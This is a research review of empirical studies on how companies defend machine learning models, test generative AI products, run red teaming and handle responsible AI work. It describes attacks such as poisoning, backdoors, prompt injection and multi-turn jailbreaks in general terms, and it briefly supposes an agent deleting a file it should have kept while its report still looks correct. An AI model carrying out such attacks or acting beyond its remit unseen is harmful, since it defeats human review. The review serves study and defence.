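Asking people whether they use a defence works only if they would recognise one. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that many practitioners did not recognise defences. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals had refused to take part. Participants drew their systems and discussed where an attacker might strike. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says the pandemic forced them online, so they probably took place later.

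Thirteen of the 15 mentioned some kind of defence, and all 13 named a general security measure such as passwords or encryption. Eight also mentioned something that makes it harder to attack the model itself, but they often used it for another reason:

| Technique | Participants who used it for another reason | Participants who saw it as protection |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 3 | 2 |
| Explainable models | 2 | 1 |
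| Retraining | 2 | 2 |

One participant's team used cases where the model's output was uncertain to train a second version. The team wanted a more accurate model, but retraining can also hinder attackers, because an attack designed for the old model may fail on the new one. Similarly, someone who checks unusual inputs for quality may catch some that an attacker has altered. In a survey, these teams could honestly say that they did not defend their models, and the results would miss the protection they had.

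Some practitioners make the opposite mistake and believe their models are defended when they are not. A data scientist in banking told Mink and colleagues that the company's security team would stop any attack before it reached the models. But clients could query those models legitimately, and general security measures do not stop a client from using the answers to extract private data. In Bieringer and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants believed they had techniques that worked as defences, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

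One mistake raises the count and the other lowers it, so a survey's figure for the use of defences could be too high or too low. The same problem affects other safety methods, as with the practitioners who may have compared recall across groups without calling it a fairness metric. Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking what a team does at each step, such as how it handles an input when the model's confidence is low. The researchers can then decide which steps count as defences.

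### How often attacks happened and how many systems were open to them

In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, seven participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models. Another participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

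In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their AI systems. Twenty-four (17 per cent) said that someone had circumvented their systems, but only five described evasion or poisoning. Of the other 19, nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems such as botnets. Two of the five cases involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants thought might not have been deliberate. In the clearest case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and deliberately stalled or spoiled the work.

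Survey participants also explained why they considered each attack relevant or irrelevant. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data (14 people), and those who dismissed evasion most often said that attackers could not reach the inputs (11 people). Both are reasonable arguments if true. But five people who dismissed evasion referred to their training data, which an evasion attack does not alter.

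In 2023, many of the same researchers surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their data and models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the answers with the access that attacks in research papers require:

| Access open to outsiders | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None, to data, model or outputs | 25.1% |
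| Enough for evasion with full knowledge of the model | 4.1% |
| Enough for evasion without access to the model's internals | 34.6% |
| Enough for model theft through queries | 35.3% |
| Enough to plant a backdoor and trigger it | 4.7% |

These shares are calculated from all 271 participants, including those who skipped questions. Of the 203 who answered all four access questions, about a third gave outsiders no access.

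The figures support dismissing attacks that require full knowledge of a model, but they give less reason to dismiss attacks that need only queries. Most of the evasion methods in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 37 per cent of participants allowed outsiders no queries and about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, but about another 16 per cent set no limit.

Training data was also less secure than many people assumed. Among participants who said outsiders could not access their training data, at least 42 per cent took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could poison it before the company collected it. Almost half of all participants adapted models that someone else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

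### Why 20 of 21 practitioners had no defence

Mink and colleagues directly investigated why practitioners did not use defences. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them 89 dollars each for a 90-minute interview. They did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Because the participants were freelancers, these proportions may not hold at large companies with their own security departments.

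Many participants had never had a reason to learn about attacks. University courses seldom covered them, online courses and workplace security training did not, and clients rarely asked for protection. The only participant who remembered a task that explicitly involved such attacks worked for a defence contractor and said of them, "we see it all the time". Others who came across the subject often did so by chance, through a podcast or social media.

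Others knew something about the threat but misjudged it. One participant's company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, which could be enough for an evasion attack, but the participant believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Several people formed similar misconceptions even after the interviewers had given them a definition and examples, and correcting these misconceptions took a detailed discussion.

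Companies that knew about the threat didn't always act on it either. Participants cited short deadlines, the lack of ready-made tools and uncertainty about who was responsible. The defence contractor thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Another participant said a bank would reject any loss of accuracy because that would lose it money.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* is more recent, but it adds little evidence about practice. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. They also asked 15 students to try two exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. The professionals answered questions about their work and the students mainly about the exercises, so the study does not directly compare the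 two groups' views.

Among the professionals, concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues report p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 for the two security results. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if none exists. They ran six such tests, and neither security result falls below the threshold of about 0.008 set by a standard correction for multiple testing. Both results do fit the earlier finding of Grosse and colleagues (2022) that practitioners who knew about adversarial machine learning worried more about attacks and had more protective measures in place.

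### Ignorance or good judgement?

Practitioners may have left their models undefended because they did not know about the threat, or because they correctly judged that the attacks in research papers were too unlikely to be worth defending against.

A company could be rational to leave its models undefended. If a model makes a million decisions a year, for example, and a defence would cause one extra error per hundred decisions, the defence would add 10,000 errors a year, whether or not anyone attacks. If a successful attack would cause 50,000 errors and the defence would prevent all of them, the company would need to expect such an attack at least once every five years for the defence to be worthwhile, even before paying for the extra computation. About half the participants in the 2022 survey rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, while 17 per cent rated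 it high or very high.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that many threats do not justify robust models, because an attack is unlikely or because a company can manage the risk better by other means. This is a reason to forgo defences that take a lot of effort, but it doesn't explain why companies go without simple ones. Grosse and colleagues point out that limiting the number of queries is straightforward, yet about 16 per cent of participants in their 2023 survey allowed an unlimited number.

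Rational neglect also requires somebody to have considered the risk, and the people in the studies by Boenisch and colleagues and Mink and colleagues who had never heard of the attacks cannot have done so. Some of them may still have been safe because their companies gave outsiders little access to their models. In the 2023 survey, knowledge of AI security had no significant correlation with how much access a company gave outsiders, which suggests that companies kept their models closed for other reasons, such as the nature of their business.

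Companies may not notice attacks, so the small number of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems that neglecting defences is rational. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how easily companies would detect an attack, but the answers centred on 50 and were too uninformative to use.

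The 2022 survey found associations that fit both explanations. Having more protective measures was associated with knowledge of the field, as one would expect if ignorance were the obstacle. It was also associated with past incidents and a higher expected risk, as one would expect if companies were weighing the danger. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, so the finding is not specifically about technical defences such as adversarial training. It is also unclear what caused what, since people who worry about attacks may then learn about them.

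A better test would have each team assess its own system, then have an independent security tester check who can reach it and how much damage an attack could do. If undefended systems were mostly closed and their teams could explain why that protected them, this would support the view that the neglect was rational. If teams left open and closed systems undefended equally often, ignorance would be more likely. Researchers could also explain the attacks to a randomly chosen half of the teams. If ignorance were the main cause, teams with exposed systems should add defences more often after the explanation than similar teams that did not receive it. Neither survey by Grosse and colleagues can provide this test, because the 2022 survey counted protective measures and the 2023 survey measured access, so no one can match the two for the same system.

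The existing evidence suggests that many practitioners knew little about attacks on their models, and that leaving models undefended was often harmless where outsiders had no access. Neglect is much harder to justify for systems that are open to the public and worth attacking. Mink and colleagues list real attacks on such systems. Attackers poisoned the malware detector VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, and others fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a financial company, to impersonate its customers.

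Language models make this kind of exposure more common, because a public chatbot has to accept text from strangers. The most common reason for dismissing evasion in 2022, that attackers could not reach the inputs, does not apply to such a chatbot. Kakkad and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which malicious text from a user gets a model such as ChatGPT to reveal confidential information. The attacker does not need to know the model's internal parameters. Even so, a developer might get more protection from restricting the chatbot's access to confidential data than from adversarial training. The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its access figures may miss many downstream developers, who build products on other organisations' models.

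## Safety testing of generative AI products

Downstream developers have less control over their products than companies that train their own models. A chatbot can produce any text, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. Downstream developers usually can't inspect the data the model originally learned from, though some fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Their other options are to choose a different model, change the prompt (the written instructions the model receives), filter inputs and outputs, test the product before release, and monitor it afterwards.

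Commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini have built-in content filters. *Fence* (2026), which proposes a way to make additional ones, argues that a product for a particular task also needs filters suited to that task. A bank, for instance, may not want its chatbot to recommend shares, but a general filter isn't designed to block such advice. The bank could have a second large model check every answer before the customer sees it, but that adds delay and expense, so some researchers train small models for this instead.

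### What developers mean by "AI safety"

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025, since revised), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues asked developers how they deal with such problems. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and interviewed 13 of them and five people from their own network. They discarded two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16. They also recruited 130 people through Prolific for a survey and kept 86, after removing those who lacked experience, gave doubtful descriptions of their projects or failed attention checks. Finally, they classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems.

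The interviewers asked about "AI safety" without defining it. One participant took it to mean avoiding answers that were offensive or broke local laws. Another mentioned privacy and hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). A third listed racist output, stolen data, serious bugs in code copied from a model, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Over the full interviews, 13 of the 16 participants raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output, eight raised unreliability, and eight raised leaks of private data.

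Gao and colleagues conclude that practitioners consistently understood safety as preventing concrete failures in their own products. But the interviewers helped produce that result by steering participants back to technical failures when they brought up indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. The study is therefore good evidence of what developers regard as safety problems in their own work, but it can't show how much they worry about anything else. It also shows why "we work on AI safety" is hard to interpret as a survey answer, since one respondent may mean protecting customer records and another stopping a chatbot from swearing.

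### Why choosing a model was the weak point

Survey respondents rated how they treated each practice on a four-point scale, from 1 (not doing it at all) to 4 (prioritising it as a critical task). The means below combine answers about three kinds of concern: data, model behaviour and misuse.

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) | Mean survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and model selection | Studying information about the model | 5 | not in survey |
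| | Examining the content of datasets | 3 | not in survey |
| | Identifying users and what is sensitive for them | 3 | not in survey |
| Development and testing | Ensuring dataset quality | 9 | 3.25 |
| | Testing for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
| | Refining the model or system repeatedly | 11 | 3.04 |
| | Building a test dataset | 10 | 3.01 |
| | Filtering inputs and outputs | 7 | not in survey |
| Deployment and maintenance | Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 | not in survey |
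| | Collecting users' feedback | 9 | 2.86 |
| Several stages | Following security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| | Working with other teams and experts | 9 | 3.09 |
| | Keeping documentation | 10 | 2.93 |

The scale mixes frequency with priority, so readers can't tell from a score of 3 whether a team tests before every release. The survey also omits model selection. To keep it short, Gao and colleagues included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and no selection practice reached that threshold. Their finding that developers do too little at this stage therefore comes from 16 interviews. But the interviewers asked specifically about model selection, so when a participant described no checks, that is stronger evidence than usual that they made none.

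Half of the interviewees trusted the suppliers of their models, data or services to have dealt with safety. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Those who want to check a model often find little documentation. Survey respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as the most serious challenges, each with a mean of 4.26 out of 5. Company rules can also be unclear. One interviewee's employer banned any "untrusted third-party library" without explaining what counted as untrusted, so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves.

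Gao and colleagues argue that earlier checks would prevent trouble later, but they did not compare teams that did and didn't make such checks. A developer might reasonably skip the documentation and learn more by trying the model on real cases. This can reveal faults that show up in ordinary use, but not a backdoor, which stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. One interviewee looked for a related danger by reading the scripts that load a model's parameters to see whether they contained malicious code.

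In the survey, 96 per cent of respondents rated checking the content of the original model's training data as very or extremely important. Only three of the 16 interviewees described examining the content of any dataset. The interviewees and survey respondents were different people, but the contrast suggests that importance ratings are a poor guide to what developers do.

Testing ranged from casual to fairly systematic. One interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another used an automatic scoring system that passed low-scoring examples to human reviewers. A third rewrote questions that assumed American culture so that they fitted other traditions. Survey respondents were more likely to give testing low priority when dealing with misuse (27 per cent) than when dealing with model behaviour (16 per cent).

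### What the incident reports add

Gao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with the failures in the incident database. One incident could fall into several categories.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Mean importance in survey (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
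| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Content of original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and transfer of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

The categories came from the interviews, so this comparison could not uncover a danger that no developer had named. Most interviewees did not mention irresponsible use, and it had the lowest importance score in the survey, but it played a part in nearly a third of the incidents. In one, an automated personnel system dismissed employees without human oversight. About 15 per cent of incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible use, which suggests that people often trusted systems they should not have.

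This is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears, because even irresponsible use scored 4.21 out of 5, and 81 per cent of respondents called it very or extremely important. The database also depends on what becomes public, and a leak of training data may go unnoticed while a self-driving car that runs a red light makes the news. The systems also differed, with computer vision involved in 43 per cent of the incidents but 15 per cent of the respondents' projects.

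Gao and colleagues suggest that the frequent failures cast doubt on developers' testing and repairs. The database can't show whether this is right, because it doesn't count the products that worked or record which failed products had been tested. It does give developers a reason to watch how people use a product after release. Collecting users' feedback had the lowest score of any practice in the survey, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it.

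### Red teaming at the end of development

Red teaming could reveal some of these problems before release. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or were closely involved in it. Ten worked at technology companies, including two at firms hired to attack clients' systems. Five were university researchers, and the other two combined university and government work. More than half had less than a year's experience.

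Red teaming usually began after the software was complete, and sometimes just before its public release, so a serious finding could require expensive changes and delay the launch. One hired red team got into an AI weather system through a backdoor and could pause the sensors that supplied it. The defenders, called the blue team, had no way to fix the flaw. According to the tester, furious managers ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the blue team to win. The managers could still truthfully say that the system had been through red teaming.

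Some organisations tested only for outputs that the authorities might punish. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would reproduce them. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but aimed to be the second least. Checking for listed keywords would miss misleading medical advice written in ordinary words. Such lists reflect Chinese content rules, so this kind of minimal testing may be less common elsewhere.

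Red teamers rarely used research on the people they were meant to protect. When asked who those people were, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers". Of the 15 people interviewed after two initial interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester used ChatGPT to write many versions of pieces of misinformation, so that a small team could attack a model with far more material.

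The testers often had little authority. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and in another project six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. These accounts come from one side of a dispute, and Ren and colleagues did not report the managers' versions. The accounts still show how a company can carry out red teaming and leave known faults in place.

### How test data carry old definitions of harm

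Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied the prompts that red teamers use. Most of the 22 interviewees were students and only three came from industry, so the interviews mainly show how researchers work. Their choices can still affect products, because companies can reuse the datasets that researchers publish.

Twelve participants created datasets and ten reused existing ones. Reuse makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but it also means relying on someone else's judgement of what is harmful, which participants seldom questioned. One who did removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known test set, because he disagreed with their labels. Participants who wrote their own prompts also made judgements about what to include. One team working on social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

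Most participants treated red teaming as a search for prompts that break a model. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer. This rate can be misleading when a dataset contains many versions of the same request. Participants found this fault in two popular datasets, AdvBench and BeaverTails. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts ask in different words how to build a bomb, and the other 10 each ask for a different kind of harmful help. A model that refuses all the bomb requests and answers the rest has an attack success rate of 10 per cent, although it fails on 10 of the 11 kinds of request.

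Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also difficult. A model may refuse and then answer, or give bomb-making instructions that are made up. Two participants found it hard to judge whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had infringed copyright. With large datasets, participants often used another language model to decide. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. But another found that a model used this way could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Eight participants included some human checking.

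Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single prompts, each with one reply. A model that refuses an open request for dangerous instructions may provide them over a longer conversation in which the user hides the purpose. A developer whose chatbot holds long conversations would therefore learn little about that risk from most of these participants' tests.

### Why public tests don't fit the product

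Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, asked 12 practitioners about published tests for representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others, or fails to recognise that it exists. Half the participants worked at large technology companies. The participants knew of many datasets, benchmarks and tools, but at most two of them used any given one.

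All 12 participants had rejected public tests that were not specific enough to their product. One needed tests of workplace situations, but the available ones covered general chat. Another doubted that a dataset of racial stereotypes would contain the ones that mattered in a particular system. Many also doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender.

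Because training data is secret, testers may be unable to check whether it includes a benchmark's questions and answers. If it does, a high score may show only that the model memorized them. Half the participants were uncomfortable using public datasets and benchmarks for this reason. Even a trustworthy score may not help with a decision. One participant said that "you end up with a number" and must then work out when it becomes a problem.

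Some tests went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality. Contracts prevented one team from sending customers' data to outside tools, and licences ruled out certain datasets. Other teams had no time to search for a test and found it quicker to write one. Participants also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce, so a team that didn't measure a harm may still have known about it.

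The interviewers asked directly whether tests had failed on validity, specificity and several other criteria, which would have encouraged complaints. Recruitment probably had a similar effect, as Harvey and colleagues suspect that people who had struggled with public tests were more willing to talk. They sent 73 emails to practitioners they did not know and obtained one interview. Several of the researchers had faced the same difficulties in their own jobs.

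Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found much the same for benchmarks in general in *More than Marketing?*. They interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight working in research, eight on products and three in policy. Five were PhD students, and the product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist. Participants found benchmarks useful for comparing two models or two versions of one model. A sharp fall in the score could stop a project, but a good score was seldom enough to justify a launch. One participant compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

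The mismatch is worse for safety because companies define it differently. One participant who developed tests for safety features could not use public benchmarks because his tests had to follow his company's policy. He also thought it impossible to know how people would use a model. Hardy and colleagues report broad agreement that benchmarks need human evaluation alongside them, though many participants said its cost deterred them.

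### The case against home-made tests

Ten of the 12 people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had created their own tests. Other teams rely on informal judgement. *Results-Actionability Gap*, based on interviews held between February and May 2025, describes "vibe checks", in which people try a product and form an impression of its answers. It defends them as a necessary response to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. It also summarises a Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6 per cent of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3 per cent of teams had proper means of evaluation.

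The main objection to home-made tests is that outsiders can't interpret the results. If two companies each report that their chatbot passed 95 per cent of its safety tests, the safer product may be the one with the harder test. Harvey and colleagues warn that the public may not understand such tests. A researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues valued benchmarks because everyone knows they are all measuring the same thing. A shared measure matters to customers choosing between products and to regulators judging whether a product is safe enough.

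Home-made tests can also miss faults that developers have not thought of. A developer told Gao and colleagues that he ended up dealing with the problems he saw and not with those he hadn't expected. Small tests can miss rare faults too. An organisation in the study by Harvey and colleagues preferred a short list of cases, perhaps 30, that a system must always pass. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in every 100 requests of some kind, it has about a 74 per cent chance (0.99^30) of passing 30 randomly chosen requests. The team would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A short list is useful for checking that a known fault has not returned, but passing it is weak evidence that a product is safe.

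Harvey and colleagues propose public tests made of separate parts that a team can adapt, with a clear definition of what each part measures and typical scores for comparison. They accept that a test becomes harder to reuse elsewhere as it becomes more specific to one product. A team could reduce this problem by running a shared set of questions unchanged and adding its own. Publishing the added questions would let others check them, but future models might then learn the answers in training. Having an independent examiner check the questions in confidence would avoid that, at some cost to the company.

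A better test also doesn't guarantee a better product. *Results-Actionability Gap* describes a gap between finding faults and being able to fix them. A team may know that its product gives bad answers but not whether the cause is the prompt, the model, or the component that retrieves documents for the model. Tools that score safety automatically have a similar limit. In *DialogGuard* (2025), 12 practitioners, including clinical psychologists, tried a tool that rates and explains the risks in a chatbot's replies. They found that the explanations helped them reword prompts, but several would treat the tool as a second opinion and make the final decision themselves. The researchers supplied the tool, so this is evidence only that practitioners tried it.

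### Products that act

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences, too many for any team to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing agents' behaviour thoroughly costs too much for most companies that deploy them, so people need to supervise agents while they run.

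Many companies had already limited what their agents could do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 in-depth interviews with deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. Seventy per cent relied on prompting existing models instead of training them further.

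Short runs give people a chance to notice a mistake before the agent builds on it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that reviewers can't reliably catch errors by looking only at an agent's output. For example, an agent might delete a file it should have kept and still produce a correct report, and a reviewer who reads only the report would approve it. As companies let agents run longer, each review will have to cover more actions.

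## Organisational reasons why methods go unused

A team may have a test that suits its product and still not run it, because of how the company divides time, credit and authority. Much of the evidence comes from people who try to get their colleagues to use such methods. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. The paper calls these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to persuade colleagues they have no power to instruct.

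### No time before launch

Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly but resisted suggestions that might delay a launch. Product managers control the schedule, and company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee recalled teams answering, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when fixing a problem could delay the launch. Suppose a fairness test takes two days and the launch is two weeks away. If the model does badly for one group, and collecting better data would take two months, the team must either miss its date or launch with a known fault. A team that expects this can avoid the choice by not testing. Interviewees reported better experiences when they joined at the design stage and could still change a project's direction,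 though Ali and colleagues did not compare products reviewed early with those reviewed late.

Deadlines also make testing shallower. A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which practitioners had time only for surface-level bias checks. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from a range of roles and industries described workplaces that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection.

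### Metrics and promotions that reward shipping

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven of the interviewees did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs. One said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Interviewees most often said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. An engineer who spends a week comparing error rates across groups therefore has a week less for the work that leads to promotion.

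Companies often guide their teams with a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users. Some product teams told Ali and colleagues' interviewees that fairness work would make their models less accurate or make the teams miss revenue targets. Dave, an interviewee who worked in trust and safety, often heard this fear but had not seen it come true.

The benefit of preventing harm is hard to prove. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for evidence that slowing users down would cost the company less than the harm it prevented. He saw no evidence convincing enough while he was there, and the company continued to favour features that increased engagement. Staff who offered fairness toolkits were similarly asked for numbers. Engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could give them a clear answer.

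There is some evidence that changing incentives changes what practitioners do. Deng and colleagues report that some companies have made documenting model evaluations part of employees' performance targets, and that this kept people doing it even though it was laborious. But managers can count documents more easily than they can judge their quality, and some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics.

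### No clear owner

One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues raised algorithmic fairness at work and was asked, "Whose job is this?" Schiff and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Engineers may feel responsible for a product's quality and managers for its revenue, while both expect someone else to deal with its effects on society. Ethicists or social scientists hired to do this may have only an advisory role.

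Unclear ownership can stop even a simple fairness test, because an ethics specialist may know which metric to use while only the engineer knows how the model works. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams tried to hand all the work to ethics staff, who didn't understand the model as the product team did. Frequent reorganisations made cooperation harder by breaking up working relationships. James, for example, had three bosses during a three-month internship.

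*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) examines how people get around these obstacles. The researchers held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. Participants explained fairness to colleagues, turned abstract guidelines into concrete tasks, and reconciled the ways different professions measure success, which the researchers call bridging. This work was often invisible and went beyond their job descriptions. One machine learning engineer used spare time to write materials to teach teammates about fairness.

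Participants also "piggybacked" on procedures their companies already required, such as privacy assessments. This gives fairness a place in the schedule without a new process, but participants worried that it would compromise their aims. Privacy and fairness can conflict, because a privacy assessment may encourage a team to collect less personal data, while a fairness test may need more. A weakness of bridging is that the work may stop when the person doing it changes jobs.

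### Staff without authority

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The study covers software in general, but it gives the clearest account of what happens when someone finds a problem and lacks the authority to fix it.

One engineer's manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work. Another engineer had to build a feature that rounded houses' coordinates, which could wrongly deny their owners flood insurance. He suggested flagging houses near a boundary for further checks,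 but the client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he refused to do the work, and he resigned.

Both engineers already knew what was wrong and how to reduce the harm, so a better tool for finding problems would not have helped them. By contrast, when one of them reported a possible error in a simulation of construction cranes, his employer, nervous after several recent crane accidents, investigated and found a data entry mistake. Widder and colleagues argue that concerns are harder to resolve the more they challenge an organisation's goals. Managers often want to fix a bug, but they may have ordered a harmful feature themselves, and if the concern is about the whole business, there is little they could agree to change.

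Companies seem likely to adopt methods for finding bugs more readily than methods that might show a product should not exist. Rakova and colleagues asked 13 small groups at a workshop about the problem of authority, and several recommended giving people and committees at many levels of a company the right to veto an AI system. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no comparable right. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team gets in the way of a launch.

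External auditors have similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The survey counted auditors with even one ignored recommendation, so the figure does not measure how much advice companies ignore. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that ethical oversight also lost influence at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but it relies on public documents and reports, which reveal little about individual decisions.

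### Penalties for raising problems

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, but he left because he expected to be the one who would discover a serious problem near a launch and have to report it without any protection. Someone in that position has a reason not to look too closely, because they would have to confront more powerful people if they found a serious fault and would get little credit if they found nothing.

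How much a person can risk depends partly on money and immigration status. Widder and colleagues' participants said savings or supportive parents had made it easier to object, and dependants had made it harder. One pointed out that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. A contractor in the aid sector who had raised a concern recalled a director saying that the contractor's career there was more or less over. Ali and colleagues' participants said people from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure, although they were often the most committed to the work.

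Objecting sometimes works. One engineer refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he feared it would endanger patients, and he told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others resisted in secret, including one who deliberately did a poor job on a system for getting around spam filters. Secret resistance can leave managers unaware of the concern behind the poor work.

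IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a larger survey of 421 developers, which researchers in Oslo published in January 2026. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye when put in a compromising position. These answers show that staying silent is common, but not how often developers do so because they fear punishment.

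### Small firms have authority but little money

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups and other companies outside the large technology firms. Compared with those firms, these companies generally gave individual employees more power to make decisions, but had less money and less developed methods for checking bias. Hopkins and Booth write that nearly every organisation was seriously concerned about releasing biased models, but they cite only 11 of the 17 interviewees in support.

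Training the same model several times on the same data can produce versions with different faults, so large companies often train several and release the best. A pet-care startup that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to do this, and each time it retrained its model on new data, performance could drop unpredictably. It therefore put off adding more varied data, its main way of reducing bias, until users' needs made it unavoidable.

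Five interviewees relied on people to catch a model's mistakes. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup considered its model's blind spots low risk because they might lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth object that the patient might disagree, and that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better on their own.

Giving safety staff a veto would do little for companies like these, because the person who worries about bias may already run the engineering team. They need methods that take fewer resources to use. Some products may also need less checking. Hopkins and Booth accept that valuing homes carries more risk than recommending shirts, but they warn against assuming that a shirt recommender can do no harm.

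### What "more than 120 papers" means

Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers in their 2026 review, about three-quarters, mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This count, like the review's others, does not measure what share of companies do this, and several papers may describe the same large company.

Most papers could mention a complaint that few practitioners would make. Suppose only 5 per cent of practitioners would say that their company gives AI safety and fairness work low priority, and each study interviewed 27 practitioners at random, which is the mean number for interview studies in the review. The chance that at least one person in a study would make the complaint is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75 per cent. If every study reported the complaint whenever it came up, about 120 of the 161 papers would mention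 it.

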